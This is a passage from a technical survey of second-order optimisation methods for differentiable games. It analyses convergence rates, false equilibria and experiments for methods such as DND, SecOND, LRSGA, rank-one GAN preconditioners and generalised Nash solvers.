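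The limit on the step size, by contrast, does depend on the smallest eigenvalue. The factor stays between −1 and 1 only if α < 4λ for every λ, so here α must be below 4. The earlier version takes a maximum over the eigenvalues instead, which would allow step sizes up to 400. A step size of 400 multiplies the error in the flat direction by −199.

If the curvatures range from m to M, the best step size is 4mM/(m + M), and the error factor is then

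(M − m)/(M + m).

This equals the best factor for LSS. Near an equilibrium, DND therefore needs as many steps as LSS when both use their best step sizes, and each DND step takes more computation. The lack of published rates for the competing methods was thus not evidence that they were slower.

### What the regularisation changes

The matrix J + Jᵀ has no inverse where an own-player Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. DND therefore adds b times the identity to it, which changes the error factor to

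1 − α/(2λ + b).

The proof that only equilibria attract DND includes b, but the rate proof in the earlier version of the paper omits it. In a simple case with λ = 1, b = 2 and α = 1, each step leaves 75% of the error, rather than the 50% obtained by omitting b.

A larger b can also speed up convergence by bringing the values of 2λ + b relatively closer together. With the best step size, the factor becomes (M − m)/(M + m + b). For curvatures of 1 and 100, b = 100 lowers it from 0.98 to 0.49, so each additional digit of accuracy takes just over three steps instead of 115. When b is very large and α is close to b, the DND step is almost the Newton step.

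If b is too large, DND can also converge to the same false equilibria as Newton's method. A negative curvature λ repels the iterates only while 2λ + b is negative. In Example 2, x's own curvature is −1, so the false equilibrium repels DND when b is below 2 and attracts it when b is above 2. With b = 3, 2λ + b is 1 for x and 9 for y, and DND converges to the origin for every step size below 2. Raising b to make the linear solves easier can therefore remove the property that distinguishes DND from Newton's method.

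The earlier version also appears to reverse the sign condition on b for the maximising player. The minus sign in J already turns y's problem into a minimisation, so y's block of J + Jᵀ, like x's, is positive definite at an equilibrium. Both players therefore need b to be positive or zero. For example, if y's own-player curvature is 1 and b is −3, then 2λ + b = −1, and DND moves away from a true equilibrium.

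### Why SecOND starts with Gauss-Newton steps

DND tests the curvature at the players' current point, which may differ from the curvature at the equilibrium. In the cubic game f = x³/3 + x²/2 + 10xy − y²/2, the origin is a strict local Nash equilibrium and (−101, −1010) is a false one. At (−10, −100), the curvature in x is −19, compared with 1 at the origin, so DND moves x to the left, away from the origin. A full Gauss-Newton step from the same point takes x to 1.2, where the curvature in x is positive and DND moves toward the origin.

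SecOND accordingly uses damped Gauss-Newton steps until they become short, and then switches to DND. In the first stage, an Armijo line search controls the length of each step. It tries the full step d first, then shorter fractions t of it, for example 1/2, 1/4 and so on, until the merit function m = ½‖ω‖² has fallen far enough:

m(z + td) ≤ m(z) + ct(∇m)ᵀd,

where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Without damping, (∇m)ᵀd = −2m, so the condition is that the step multiplies m by at most 1 − 2ct.

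The choice of c affects the convergence rate. In a quadratic game, taking a fraction t of the step multiplies the game gradient by 1 − t and m by (1 − t)², which passes the test only if t ≤ 2(1 − c). With c = 0.9, the search never accepts more than a fifth of the step, so at least 80% of the error remains after each iteration. c must be below 1/2 to guarantee full steps near a solution, and therefore quadratic convergence.

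In the cubic game, J is nearly singular at (−50, −500), and the full undamped step from there sends x to 2,500. Without a line search, the method needs 11 steps to bring x within 10⁻¹³ of the equilibrium. With a line search and a small c, it rejects the full step and the fractions from 1/2 to 1/32, accepts 1/64 of the step, and reaches the same accuracy in five steps. The search requires six extra evaluations of ω.

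### A fast rate to the first critical point

The quadratic bound of Gupta and colleagues applies to the Gauss-Newton stage. Its constant is KL/σ², where K and L are the Lipschitz constants of ω and J, and σ is a lower bound on the singular values of J. The bound guarantees progress only if the stage starts less than σ²/(KL) from the critical point. It also requires full steps and damping that shrinks at least in proportion to ‖ω‖.

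In the cubic game, K is about 11.2, L is 2 and σ is 9 within distance 1 of the origin, so the constant is about 0.28. From (1, 0), the bound allows an error of up to 0.28 after one step, while the actual error after an undamped step is 0.098.

The bound does not include the own-player Hessians. The cubic game illustrates the consequence with two nearby starting points, (−50, −500) and (−51, −510). The table shows the undamped Gauss-Newton steps, with the line search, from each point.

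| Step | x from the first start | x from the second start | Length of ω in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −50 | −51 | 2,550 |
| 1 | −10.2 | −90.8 | 923 |
| 2 | 1.28 | −102.28 | 131 |
| 3 | 0.016 | −101.016 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | −101.0000025 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The merit function has the same value at each step of both runs, so the line search makes the same decisions, yet the first run approaches the true equilibrium and the second approaches the false one. The guarantee for SecOND in the paper's abstract is therefore limited to superlinear convergence to the neighbourhood of a point that satisfies the first-order conditions, and every critical point satisfies them.

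The two runs differ only after the switch to DND. Near the true equilibrium, both own-player curvatures are 1, and DND with α = 2 converges almost immediately. In a game whose own-player curvatures differ widely, the first stage would converge quadratically, but DND would then compute the last digits at only a linear rate.

Near the false equilibrium, x's own curvature is −201, and each DND step multiplies x's distance from it by 1 + α/402. Even with α = 2, the distance takes about 2,600 steps to grow from 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1. With α = 0.001, it takes about five million. LSS needs three steps with a step size of 1/2, which is its best step size at the true equilibrium, and about 40 with a step size of 0.001. So DND leaves a false equilibrium most slowly when that equilibrium is a sharp maximum of a player's cost, which is when the player has most to gain by moving.

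A solver that stops when ‖ω‖ falls below 10⁻³ would accept the false equilibrium at step 4 of the second run, because DND leaves it too slowly to have moved measurably by then. The line search also has to be turned off after the switch, because leaving a critical point increases m. If the solver resumed Gauss-Newton steps as soon as its steps grew long again, it could return to the same point.

Checking the eigenvalues of the own-player Hessians at the switch would avoid much of this. If all are positive, the solver can continue with Gauss-Newton steps and keep the quadratic rate. It needs DND only if the check fails. Bao and Zhang's |Hᵢ|⁻¹ preconditioner builds the same idea into a single update.

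A method for matrix games runs its two stages in the opposite order. In a matrix game, each player chooses probabilities over a finite list of actions, and the expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Direct Second-Order Method for Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, start with a first-order method, Predictive Regret Matching⁺, and switch to a form of Newton's method near an equilibrium. The hybrid converges superlinearly at the end, and it was at least about ten times as fast as the first-order method when they required high precision. This order works because matrix games have no false equilibria. In a non-convex game, the final stage also has to detect false equilibria and move away from them.

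### Points where Jᵀω is zero

Both stages of SecOND compute their steps from Jᵀω, so neither moves at a point where Jᵀω is zero but ω is not. Gupta and colleagues assume the game has no such points.

The cubic game violates this assumption. At (−50.5, −252.5), the game gradient is about (−25, 252), so both players could lower their costs, but Jᵀω = 0. This point is a saddle of the merit function m between the two critical points, so steps that reduce m tend to move away from it. Because x's own curvature there is −100, DND reverses the direction of x's move, which can make the saddle attracting. With b = 0 and a damping of 0.1 in the Gauss-Newton system, DND converges to this saddle from nearby starts for every step size below 2.

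The assumption therefore matters more after the switch. The failure is easy to detect because ‖ω‖ settles at about 254, but the solver still has no way to continue.

### SeCoND: convex constraints

SeCoND handles games in which the players' joint choice must stay in a convex set. After each step, it projects the result onto the set by moving to the nearest allowed point. The constraints may be coupled, so that one player's choice limits the others'. A solution of such a game is a generalised Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain from a small change that the constraints allow while the others stay put. According to the abstract, the extension keeps the guarantee that the method converges only to local equilibria.

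The earlier argument applies unchanged in the interior of the set. On the boundary, the proof shows only that, to first order, no player can lower its cost by moving in an allowed direction. A player whose cost has zero slope in some allowed direction may still be at a maximum in that direction.

*STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games* (2026) gives a game that has first-order solutions but no local Nash equilibrium. Two players choose numbers x and y between 0 and 1. The first receives (x − y)² and the second loses the same amount. The second player can gain by moving closer whenever the numbers differ, and the first can gain by moving away whenever they are equal. STON'R is therefore designed to find first-order solutions, which exist for every smooth function in the paper's setting.

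Projected DND steps can converge to a false equilibrium in this game. Suppose x is larger than y, b is zero, and the damping in the Gauss-Newton system is negligible. The Gauss-Newton step would bring the players together at the midpoint. DND reverses the first player's move and keeps the second's, so x and y both rise by α(x − y)/8 and the gap stays the same. When x reaches 1, the projection holds it there while y keeps rising towards 1. The players converge to (1, 1), where both slopes are zero but the first player could gain by lowering x. The local analysis of DND does not rule this out because J is singular everywhere in this game, and (1, 1) satisfies the boundary condition.

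### The experiments

Gupta and colleagues first tested the methods from 10,000 starting points on a function of two variables. In one run, SecOND took 7 iterations, DND 5,405 and LSS 75, but LSS ended at a point that wasn't a local Nash equilibrium. They note that the test violates an assumption of Mazumdar and colleagues' convergence theorem for LSS, so the failure doesn't contradict the theorem. The experiments also violated SecOND's assumption about Jᵀω.

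The difference between 7 and 5,405 iterations is little evidence of the methods' best rates, because SecOND used a line search while the other methods used a fixed step size of 0.001. In Example 1, DND with this step size removes only 0.05% of the error per iteration, so each additional correct digit takes about 4,600 iterations. With α = 2, it reaches the equilibrium in one iteration. Near a solution, a step size 100 times as large would need about a hundredth as many iterations, as long as the method remained stable.

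Using the same step size for LSS and DND does not make the comparison fair either. Multiplying the objective of Example 1 by 100 leaves the equilibrium unchanged but makes the LSS direction 100 times as long and the DND direction one hundredth as long. With a step size of 0.001, LSS then needs about 10 iterations per digit of accuracy and DND about 460,000. Dividing the objective by 100 instead would give DND the advantage. A fair comparison would tune each method separately or give every method a line search.

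The second test trained a small GAN to fit a distribution with four separate clusters (modes). It shows that the steps work on a neural network, but fitting the modes is not evidence of a strict local Nash equilibrium. At the ideal GAN solution described earlier, the generator's own Hessian is zero. The factor for the generator's variables is then 1 − α/b, so the regularisation alone determines whether DND stays there. The damping in these experiments also need not tend to zero, so the quadratic bound may not apply to them.

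Researchers disagree about whether a GAN should end at such a point. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, which looked for circling in GANs trained on real-world data, argues that reaching a local Nash equilibrium may matter less than expected. The two-variable test is therefore more relevant to SecOND's central claim, because the type of every critical point can be checked there.

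### Four linearisations compared

Near a critical point, each method below multiplies the error by I − ηG, where η is the step size and G is the linearisation in the table. The LSS row uses the scaling from the earlier section. Mazumdar and colleagues include a factor of 1/2, which only doubles the best step size. The DND row assumes b = 0.

LSS and DND reach the equilibrium of Example 1 in one step only because the two players' own curvatures are equal there. Newton's factor is zero at η = 1 for every invertible J, so only Newton's method converges quadratically in general.

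| Method | Linearisation G | Factor on Example 1 | Best factor on Example 1 | Factor at η = 0.001 | False equilibrium of Example 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDA | J | √(1 − 2η + 101η²) | 0.995, at η = 1/101 | 0.9990 | Attracts |
| LSS | J + Jᵀ | 1 − 2η | 0, at η = 1/2 | 0.9980 | Repels |
| DND | (J + Jᵀ)⁻¹ | 1 − η/2 | 0, at η = 2 | 0.9995 | Repels |
| Newton | I | 1 − η | 0, at η = 1 | 0.9990 | Attracts |

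## 2024 to 2026: low-rank substitutes for the game Jacobian

A step of symplectic gradient adjustment takes about as much computation as seven gradients, and a Newton step takes far more. Recent methods are designed to get some of the benefit of curvature with about as much computation as one gradient. They replace all or part of the game Jacobian J with a matrix built from gradients they already compute.

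### A rank-one preconditioner for GANs

Mishra, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *A Gauss-Newton Approach for Min-Max Optimization in Generative Adversarial Networks*, replace the curvature matrix with

λI + vvᵀ, with 0 < λ < 1,

where v is the stacked gradient of both players. This is the outer-product kind of Gauss-Newton matrix, not JᵀJ. They define v as the direction in which each player improves, so v = −ω and vvᵀ = ωωᵀ. The update applies the inverse of this matrix to v and then subtracts v itself:

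z ← z + h[(λI + vvᵀ)⁻¹v − v].

The Sherman-Morrison formula gives the inverse of a matrix that differs from a multiple of the identity by a rank-one term:

(λI + vvᵀ)⁻¹ = (1/λ)[I − vvᵀ/(λ + ‖v‖²)].

Multiplying by v leaves v/(λ + ‖v‖²). The whole update is therefore

z ← z − h[1/(λ + ‖ω‖²) − 1]ω.

The bracketed factor is a scalar, so the preconditioner changes only the length and sign of a step along the game gradient. Near a critical point this factor tends to 1/λ − 1, and the method becomes GDA with step size h(1/λ − 1), which is 9h for λ = 0.1. It is therefore as slow as GDA on Example 1, at 463 steps per digit, and it also converges to the false equilibrium of Example 2.

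The bracket is zero when ‖ω‖² = 1 − λ. When ‖ω‖² is larger, the bracket is negative and both players move uphill on their own cost functions. In Example 1 with λ = 0.1, this happens at every point more than 0.094 from the equilibrium. From (1, 0), the iterates move outward for every step size. If the method did not subtract v, the step would always point downhill.

Mishra and colleagues prove local convergence to critical points where all eigenvalues of J have positive real parts. They also state that such critical points are local Nash equilibria, but Example 2 is a counterexample to that claim.

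The experiments use a different algorithm, which the proof does not cover. It divides each entry of the gradient by a running root-mean-square of that entry's past values, as the optimiser Adam does. The step is then the negative of this rescaled gradient, whose entries are typically around 1, plus a term no longer than ‖v‖/λ. With the λ = 0.1 used in the experiments, the rescaled gradient dominates whenever most gradient entries are well below 0.1. The method is then close to RMSProp, which is essentially Adam without momentum. (This step goes downhill only if v stands for ω, the opposite of the sign in the proof.)

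The main test was training GANs on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The inception score uses a pretrained classifier to rate the quality and variety of generated images, and higher scores are better.

| Method | Highest inception score in each of three runs | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-one preconditioner with Adam-style scaling | 5.77 to 5.82 | 0.184 |
| Consensus optimisation | 5.72 to 5.76 | 0.25 |
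| Adam | 5.38 to 5.65 | 0.186 |
| Competitive gradient descent, adaptive version | 5.52 to 5.60 | 35.3 |

The times support the claim that the method needs no more computation than Adam. Competitive gradient descent took about 190 times as long because it solves a linear system at every step. Consensus optimisation was only a third slower than Adam, probably because the loss function in these tests includes a gradient penalty, which already requires a second differentiation. The absolute times look too short for a full pass over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images with networks of this size, so the ratios are more informative.

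The scores are weaker evidence, because the lead over consensus optimisation averages about 0.06 over three runs and the two methods minimised different losses, with gradient-penalty weights of 10 and 1. The lead did not come from information about how the players' gradients interact, since vvᵀ contains none.

### LRSGA: second derivatives from gradient differences

Symplectic gradient adjustment counters circling by adding a multiple of Aᵀω to the gradient ω, where A is the antisymmetric part of the game Jacobian J. LRSGA, a low-rank version by Vater and colleagues, estimates A from how the gradients change between steps.

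For each player i, it keeps a matrix Mᵢ that approximates player i's rows of J. Suppose the players have just taken a joint step s, and player i's gradient has changed by yᵢ. Broyden's formula then updates the estimate:

Mᵢ ← Mᵢ + (yᵢ − Mᵢs)sᵀ/‖s‖².

The new matrix maps s exactly to yᵢ and acts as before on every vector perpendicular to s. No other update with the first property changes the entries less, measured by the sum of squares. LRSGA then takes the blocks that link different players and forms

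Âᵢⱼ = ½(Mᵢⱼ − Mⱼᵢᵀ), followed by z ← z − η(ω − τÂω).

Since Aᵀ = −A, this is the original adjustment with τ in place of λ and Â in place of A. Each step needs one game gradient and no Hessian-vector products.

In Example 1, the true coupling is 10. Suppose both matrices start at zero, with η = 0.05 and τ = 0.1. The first step from (1, 0) is (−0.05, 0.5), which mostly changes y. The resulting estimate of how x's gradient responds to y is therefore accurate (9.8, when the true value is 10), but the estimate of how y's gradient responds to x is not (−0.2, when the true value is −10). Half the difference between the two estimates is 5, so the second step uses half the true coupling.

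| Step | Coupling estimate used | Distance with LRSGA | Distance with the exact correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.07 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 0.91 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 0.65 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 11.1 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 10.9 | 0.15 | 0.07 |

GDA diverges at this step size. LRSGA falls a step or two behind the exact correction while it estimates the coupling, then approaches the same rate of about five steps per digit of accuracy. LRSGA uses about five gradients per digit, compared with 36 for the exact correction and 12 for well-tuned alternating GDA.

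Two steps in perpendicular directions determine J completely when there are only two variables. With a million variables, 20,000 steps cover at most 20,000 directions, and Mᵢ keeps its initial errors in all the others.

### What the convergence proof requires

Vater and colleagues prove linear convergence near a Nash equilibrium where J is invertible and its symmetric part S is positive semidefinite. They assume that the exact correction, fixed at its equilibrium value, would shrink every small error at each step. This holds for suitable η and τ if S is positive definite. The starting point must also be close enough to the equilibrium, and the initial matrices Mᵢ must be close enough to their true values.

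The proof shows that an estimate that starts out good enough stays good enough, but not that it improves. One Broyden update can increase the error of Mᵢ by at most 2L times the distance to the equilibrium, where L is a Lipschitz constant of the second derivatives. These distances shrink geometrically, so the increases have a finite sum.

Computing accurate initial matrices requires the second derivatives that LRSGA is meant to avoid, and in practice LRSGA starts from random matrices. With a smaller τ, the initial matrices can be less accurate, but the method is also closer to GDA, which already converges locally when S is positive definite. The theorem therefore does not show that LRSGA is faster than GDA.

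Even with perfect estimates, LRSGA would converge only linearly, because the exact adjustment does. Broyden's original method uses the same kind of estimate in place of J in a Newton step and converges superlinearly, but like Newton's method it can converge to any kind of critical point. LRSGA shares this weakness in part, since with an accurate estimate it converges to the false equilibrium of Example 2, as the exact adjustment does. The matrices Mᵢ contain estimates of the own-player Hessians, which could be used to detect negative curvature early, but the update never uses them.

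### Experiments with LRSGA

The first test has two scalar players with costs (1 − x)² + 100(y − x²)² and (x − 1)² + (y − 1)². It has local Nash equilibria near (−0.995, 1) and at (1, 1), and a false equilibrium near (−0.005, 1). From four starting points, LRSGA always ended near a true equilibrium. Its random initial matrices sometimes changed which equilibrium it reached. From (1.75, −0.06), it went to (1, 1), while GDA and LRSGA with exact initial matrices went to the equilibrium near (−0.995, 1). S is indefinite at both equilibria, so the method converged even though the theorem's conditions did not hold.

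GDA also moves away from the false equilibrium in this game, so this game does not test whether LRSGA avoids false equilibria that attract GDA. Player y's gradient does not depend on x, so the eigenvalues of J are the two own-player curvatures. At the false equilibrium they are about −398 and 2, and the negative eigenvalue makes the point unstable under GDA.

The second test has 100 or 200 variables, own-player curvatures between 1 and 2, and coupling of strength 0.7 at the equilibrium. All methods used η = 0.1. LRSGA needed 17% to 18% fewer iterations than GDA when its initial matrices were random (for instance, 160 instead of 194), but about as many when they were exact, so the gain did not come from accurate curvature. Vater and colleagues suggest that the initial errors may act as a kind of damping, but they do not settle the question.

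Each LRSGA iteration also took longer, at 0.097 milliseconds with 200 variables compared with 0.020 for GDA, so GDA reached the solution in about a quarter of the time. The fixed step size also slowed GDA. With η = 2/3, GDA would remove at least 20% of the error per step near the equilibrium, gaining a digit of accuracy in at most 11 steps instead of the about 22 it took in the test.

In the third test, one network encodes images of digits and another encodes their names, and each minimises its own loss for matching the two. An epoch took about 0.19 seconds with LRSGA and 207 seconds with exact symplectic gradient adjustment, and the test losses were similar. But the exact version assembled the full matrices of mixed derivatives, although the adjustment needs only a few matrix-vector products. Vater and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and are preparing a comparison with the matrix-free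 version.

The similar losses are weak evidence about the quality of the estimates, because the experiment set τ to η/100, which is at most 0.0001. The correction therefore changes the step by at most 0.0001 times the norm of A or Â. Unless these norms are in the thousands, both methods take almost plain gradient steps.

Minibatch noise is another problem for any method based on gradient differences. Suppose random sampling gives each gradient an error of 10% of its length. The difference between two gradients from separate batches then has an error of about 14% of that length. Broyden's formula divides by the length of the step, which is roughly η times the length of the gradient, so the error in the estimated second derivatives is about 0.14/η. At η = 0.001 this error is about 140, while the coupling in Example 1 is 10. Computing both gradients on the same batch avoids most of this noise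 but requires an extra gradient per step.

### More than two players

MultiLRSGA, which Foglia and colleagues published in 2026, keeps one matrix Mᵢ for each of h players and corrects each player's step with the gradients of all the others. If every Mᵢ has an error of at most δ, the error of Â is at most (h − 1)δ. The local convergence theorem therefore requires ητ(h − 1)K < 1, where K is the Lipschitz constant of ω. The error bound is ten times as large with 11 players as with two, and making the correction a tenth as strong would offset this increase.

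The only test is a three-player game with four variables, in which MultiLRSGA converged faster and oscillated less than gradient steps with the same step size, η = 0.001. At the equilibrium, S is the identity, and even an exact correction with τ = 1, as in the test, would remove only 0.14% of the slowest-decaying error component per step, compared with 0.10% for gradient steps. With a step size of 0.33, plain gradient steps would remove about 18%.

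### Limited memory

"Low-rank" refers to the updates. The matrices Mᵢ are still stored in full, with d² entries for d variables in total. With a million variables in 32-bit precision, they would take up four terabytes.

Foglia, Pisani and Colao (2025), in *Limited Memory LRSGA Optimizer to Competitive Optimization*, therefore store only the last ℓ steps and the corresponding gradient changes, as the L-BFGS method does in ordinary minimisation. The method never forms Mᵢ. To multiply it by a vector q, it works backwards through the stored steps:

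1. For the most recent step s, compute the coefficient α = sᵀq/‖s‖² and subtract αs from q. Repeat with each older step, using what remains of q.
2. Multiply the remainder by a simple initial matrix.
3. Add α times the stored gradient change for every step.

In effect, this writes q as a combination of recent steps and replaces each step with the change in gradient that followed it. Computation and memory grow in proportion to ℓd.

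The two-player version saves more by not estimating the own-player Hessians. It assumes that each equals ε times the identity, with ε ≥ 0, on the grounds that these Hessians are positive semidefinite near an equilibrium. If x's true curvature is P, the formula wrongly attributes the remaining gradient change, (P − ε)sₓ, to y's move. This error does not vanish near the solution, and it is largest relative to the true curvature where that curvature is negative. The method therefore discards the only secant information that could reveal a false equilibrium.

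Foglia and colleagues report a Fréchet inception distance up to 30% better than Adam's, with comparable computation, when training GANs on images of handwritten digits and clothing. This distance compares the statistics of generated and real images and does not measure the players' own curvatures.

In *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA*, Foglia, Pisani and Colao (2026) extend the method to any number of players and drop the assumption about own-player Hessians. They prove linear convergence for every fixed ℓ near an equilibrium with positive definite S. Unlike the earlier proof, theirs doesn't need accurate initial matrices. It bounds the size of the correction and treats the correction as a disturbance that must be weak enough not to prevent convergence.

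That bound on τ is very conservative, and it shrinks as the memory ℓ grows. In Example 1, it guarantees convergence only for τ below about 0.0018 with ℓ = 3, and below 0.0004 with ℓ = 20. At τ = 0.0018, even the exact correction would take about 330 steps per digit of accuracy, compared with five at τ = 0.1 and 463 for GDA.

The main experiment trained a neural network to satisfy Burgers' equation, a standard model of fluid flow. Three subnetworks acted as players, each minimising the error in one region. The limited-memory method, with ℓ = 3, ran until every player's gradient was small, which took an average of 36 of the 500 steps. From there, a cooperative second phase lowered all three errors together. The total test error was 1.15 ± 0.08 over ten runs, against 1.22 ± 0.08 for the best competitor, PCGrad, at the largest learning rate.

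The gap grew to 45% and 75% at smaller learning rates, but PCGrad used those rates for its whole run, while the new method used them only in its second phase. Its first phase always used a step size of 0.1. No run replaced the first phase with plain gradient steps, so it is unknown how much the estimated curvature contributed. Foglia and colleagues acknowledge that the switching rule checks only that the gradients are small, not the second-order conditions.

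A test of the first phase alone, with five runs per setting, suggests that more memory does not reliably improve results. The table shows the mean training error.

| Stored steps ℓ | Epoch 60 | Epoch 90 | Epoch 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.29 | 7.7 × 10²⁷ | 0.72 |
| 5 | 1.26 | 1.52 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 1.24 | 1.19 | 1.16 |
| 20 | 1.19 | 1.40 | 1.35 |

At epoch 60 the error falls as ℓ increases, and at epoch 150 it rises, but the runs vary too much for either trend to be reliable. The very large value at epoch 90 comes almost entirely from one run, since the standard deviation is √5 times the mean. That run had recovered by epoch 120, but its spike shows that the correction can become unstable at a step size chosen for good performance.

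### Kronecker-factored preconditioners

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) approximates the curvature within a network, whereas the methods above approximate the coupling between players. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced K-FAC for ordinary training.

On a single training example, the gradient of a layer's weights is the Kronecker product of the layer's input a and the gradient g at its output, meaning the vector of all products of an entry of a and an entry of g. The layer's block of the outer-product matrix is therefore the average of aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ over examples. K-FAC approximates this block by the Kronecker product of two averages, that of aaᵀ and that of ggᵀ. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full block has 10¹² entries, while the two factors together have two million. The inverse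 of the Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so only the two factors need to be inverted. Martens and Grosse report that an update takes only several times as much computation as a plain stochastic gradient.

*Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) lists many uses of K-FAC with a single loss, including optimisation, Bayesian deep learning, and model pruning and merging. K-FAC has little connection to games. *Dynamic Game Theoretic Neural Optimizer* (2021) uses Kronecker factors in a game-theoretic optimiser, but the game there describes the training of one network rather than a contest between two.

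If each network in a GAN had its own K-FAC preconditioner, the combined matrix would approximate the diagonal blocks of J, layer by layer, and leave out all the coupling.

| Substitute | Part of J that it approximates | Numbers stored for d variables |
|---|---|---|
| λI + vvᵀ | None | None beyond the gradient |
| LRSGA and MultiLRSGA | Antisymmetric part | d² |
| Limited-memory versions | Antisymmetric part, along recent steps | About 2ℓd |
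| K-FAC for each player | Own-player Hessians, layer by layer | p² + q² for a layer with p inputs and q outputs |

Such a preconditioner could help when a player's own curvatures differ widely, but it does not stop the iterates from circling. In Example 1, each player's own curvature is 1, so dividing by it leaves GDA unchanged.

It also cannot represent negative curvature, because both factors are positive semidefinite. With damping, it acts as a positive definite rescaling of each player's step. In a two-player zero-sum game, every strict local Nash equilibrium still attracts short steps under any such rescaling, but a false equilibrium may also attract them. In Example 2, the false equilibrium at the origin attracts them as long as x's step size is less than three times y's. If x's step size is larger, x's own negative curvature outweighs y's response and the iterates move away from the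 origin.

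## 2009 to 2026: games with constraints and real-time planning

In many games the players share constraints, so one player's move changes what the others are allowed to do. For example, two cars cannot occupy the same place at once, and the users of a network cannot together send more data than it can carry. Like SeCoND, the methods below look for a local generalised Nash equilibrium, a point from which no player can gain by a small move that the constraints allow. But they add the constraints to the equations that Newton's method solves, instead of projecting each step onto the allowed set.

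### The joint KKT system

Suppose all players must satisfy h(z) ≤ 0. With the others held fixed, player i has an ordinary constrained minimisation problem. If the constraint is well behaved at the solution, the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions hold there for some number μᵢ, the multiplier:

∇ᵢfᵢ(z) + μᵢ∇ᵢh(z) = 0, μᵢ ≥ 0, h(z) ≤ 0, μᵢh(z) = 0.

The multiplier is the rate at which player i's cost would fall if the limit were loosened. The last condition, complementarity, requires the constraint to be active (h = 0) or the multiplier to be zero. Stacking all players' conditions gives the joint KKT system, which replaces ω = 0. Its unknowns are the players' variables and their multipliers.

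*Generalized Nash equilibrium problems and Newton methods* (Facchinei, Fischer and Piccialli, 2009) gives a small example. Player 1 minimises (x − 1)², player 2 minimises (y − ½)², and both must satisfy x + y ≤ 1. Their ideal values, x = 1 and y = ½, together violate this constraint, and every point (α, 1 − α) with α between ½ and 1 is an equilibrium. The multipliers, 2 − 2α for player 1 and 2α − 1 for player 2, show how far each player is from its ideal value. At (1, 0), player 1 has its ideal value and a multiplier of zero, while player 2 has a multiplier of 1.

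### Turning complementarity into an equation

Newton's method needs equations, but complementarity includes inequalities. The Fischer-Burmeister function combines them:

φ(a, b) = √(a² + b²) − a − b.

If φ = 0, then a + b = √(a² + b²), so a + b cannot be negative. Squaring both sides gives ab = 0, so one of a and b is zero and the other is at least zero. Setting a = μᵢ and b = −h(z) turns the three conditions on the multiplier into the single equation φ = 0.

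Facchinei and colleagues use the simpler function min(a, b), which is zero in exactly the same cases as the Fischer-Burmeister function. It has kinks wherever a = b, while Fischer-Burmeister has one only at a = b = 0. At a kink, a semismooth Newton method uses a limit of the Jacobians at nearby smooth points. If every active constraint has a positive multiplier (strict complementarity), kinks do not affect the final iterations.

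### Why a shared constraint makes the Jacobian singular

The semismooth method converges quadratically if every such limiting Jacobian at the solution is invertible. Facchinei and colleagues show that this fails whenever two players share an active constraint. Each player's conditions contain their own copy of the equation h = 0, so the Jacobian has two identical rows. In the example, with unknowns x, y, μ₁ and μ₂, it is

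```
|  2   0   1   0 |
|  0   2   0   1 |
| −1  −1   0   0 |
| −1  −1   0   0 |
```

There are only three independent equations for four unknowns, which is why the equilibria form a line.

One remedy is to require the same multiplier μ for all players. This removes one unknown and one equation, leaving an invertible 3 × 3 matrix. From x = y = μ = 0, the first Newton step ignores the constraint and goes to (1, ½). The second reaches (¾, ¼), the only equilibrium where the multipliers are equal. Such an equilibrium exists if each player's cost is convex in that player's own variables and the jointly allowed set is convex and bounded. Otherwise there may be none. For example, if the costs are −x and −2y with the same limit x + y ≤ 1, the multipliers are 1 and 2 at every equilibrium.

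The other remedy keeps separate multipliers and takes Levenberg-Marquardt steps, with damping equal to the length of the residual. Facchinei and colleagues prove that these steps converge quadratically to a solution, which need not be isolated. They assume strict complementarity and, like Ahookhosh and colleagues, an error bound under which the distance to the nearest solution is at most a constant times the length of the residual. This bound always holds when the costs are quadratic and the constraints are linear. *On Error Bounds and Newton-Type Methods for Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Izmailov and Solodov, 2012) gives a systematic way to verify it in other games.

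From x = 1, y = ½, μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 0, this method converges to the equilibrium (0.55, 0.45). The distance to the solution, measured over all four unknowns, falls from 0.47 to 0.10, 0.019, 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ and 4.7 × 10⁻⁷. If both multipliers start at ½, the method converges to (¾, ¼) instead, so the initial guess for the multipliers affects how the players divide the burden.

A model of users who share an internet buffer shows when each method applies. In the basic version, everyone's benefit drops to zero as the buffer fills, so the capacity limit is never active at an equilibrium and the plain semismooth method works. If an operator lowers the limit to keep a safety margin, the limit can become active, and a common multiplier makes the system regular again. If one privileged user is exempt from the limit but still takes up space, the argument for a common multiplier no longer holds, and only Levenberg-Marquardt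 remains.

### NashOpt

Bemporad's NashOpt library applies Levenberg-Marquardt to the joint KKT system, with the complementarity conditions written in Fischer-Burmeister form. JAX differentiates the residual automatically. Because the residual already contains first derivatives, its Jacobian contains second derivatives of the costs and constraints. Users can ask for a common multiplier, which reduces the number of unknowns.

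In one test, three players each controlled two variables under four shared linear constraints. The costs pulled player 1's variables towards 0, player 2's towards −1 and player 3's towards −2. (These targets match the printed equilibria, but the printed cost formula would give −1, −2 and −3.) Starting from zero, Levenberg-Marquardt found the equilibrium with common multipliers in 10 iterations and 230 milliseconds. Player 1 ended at (0.36, 0.04), close to its target.

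The same game has an equilibrium where players 2 and 3 are exactly at their targets and player 1 has to move to (11.06, 2.76) to satisfy the constraints. Bemporad found this equilibrium with a mixed-integer linear program, which can list several equilibria of a linear-quadratic game by trying different sets of active constraints. Each equilibrium took 5 to 10 milliseconds to find.

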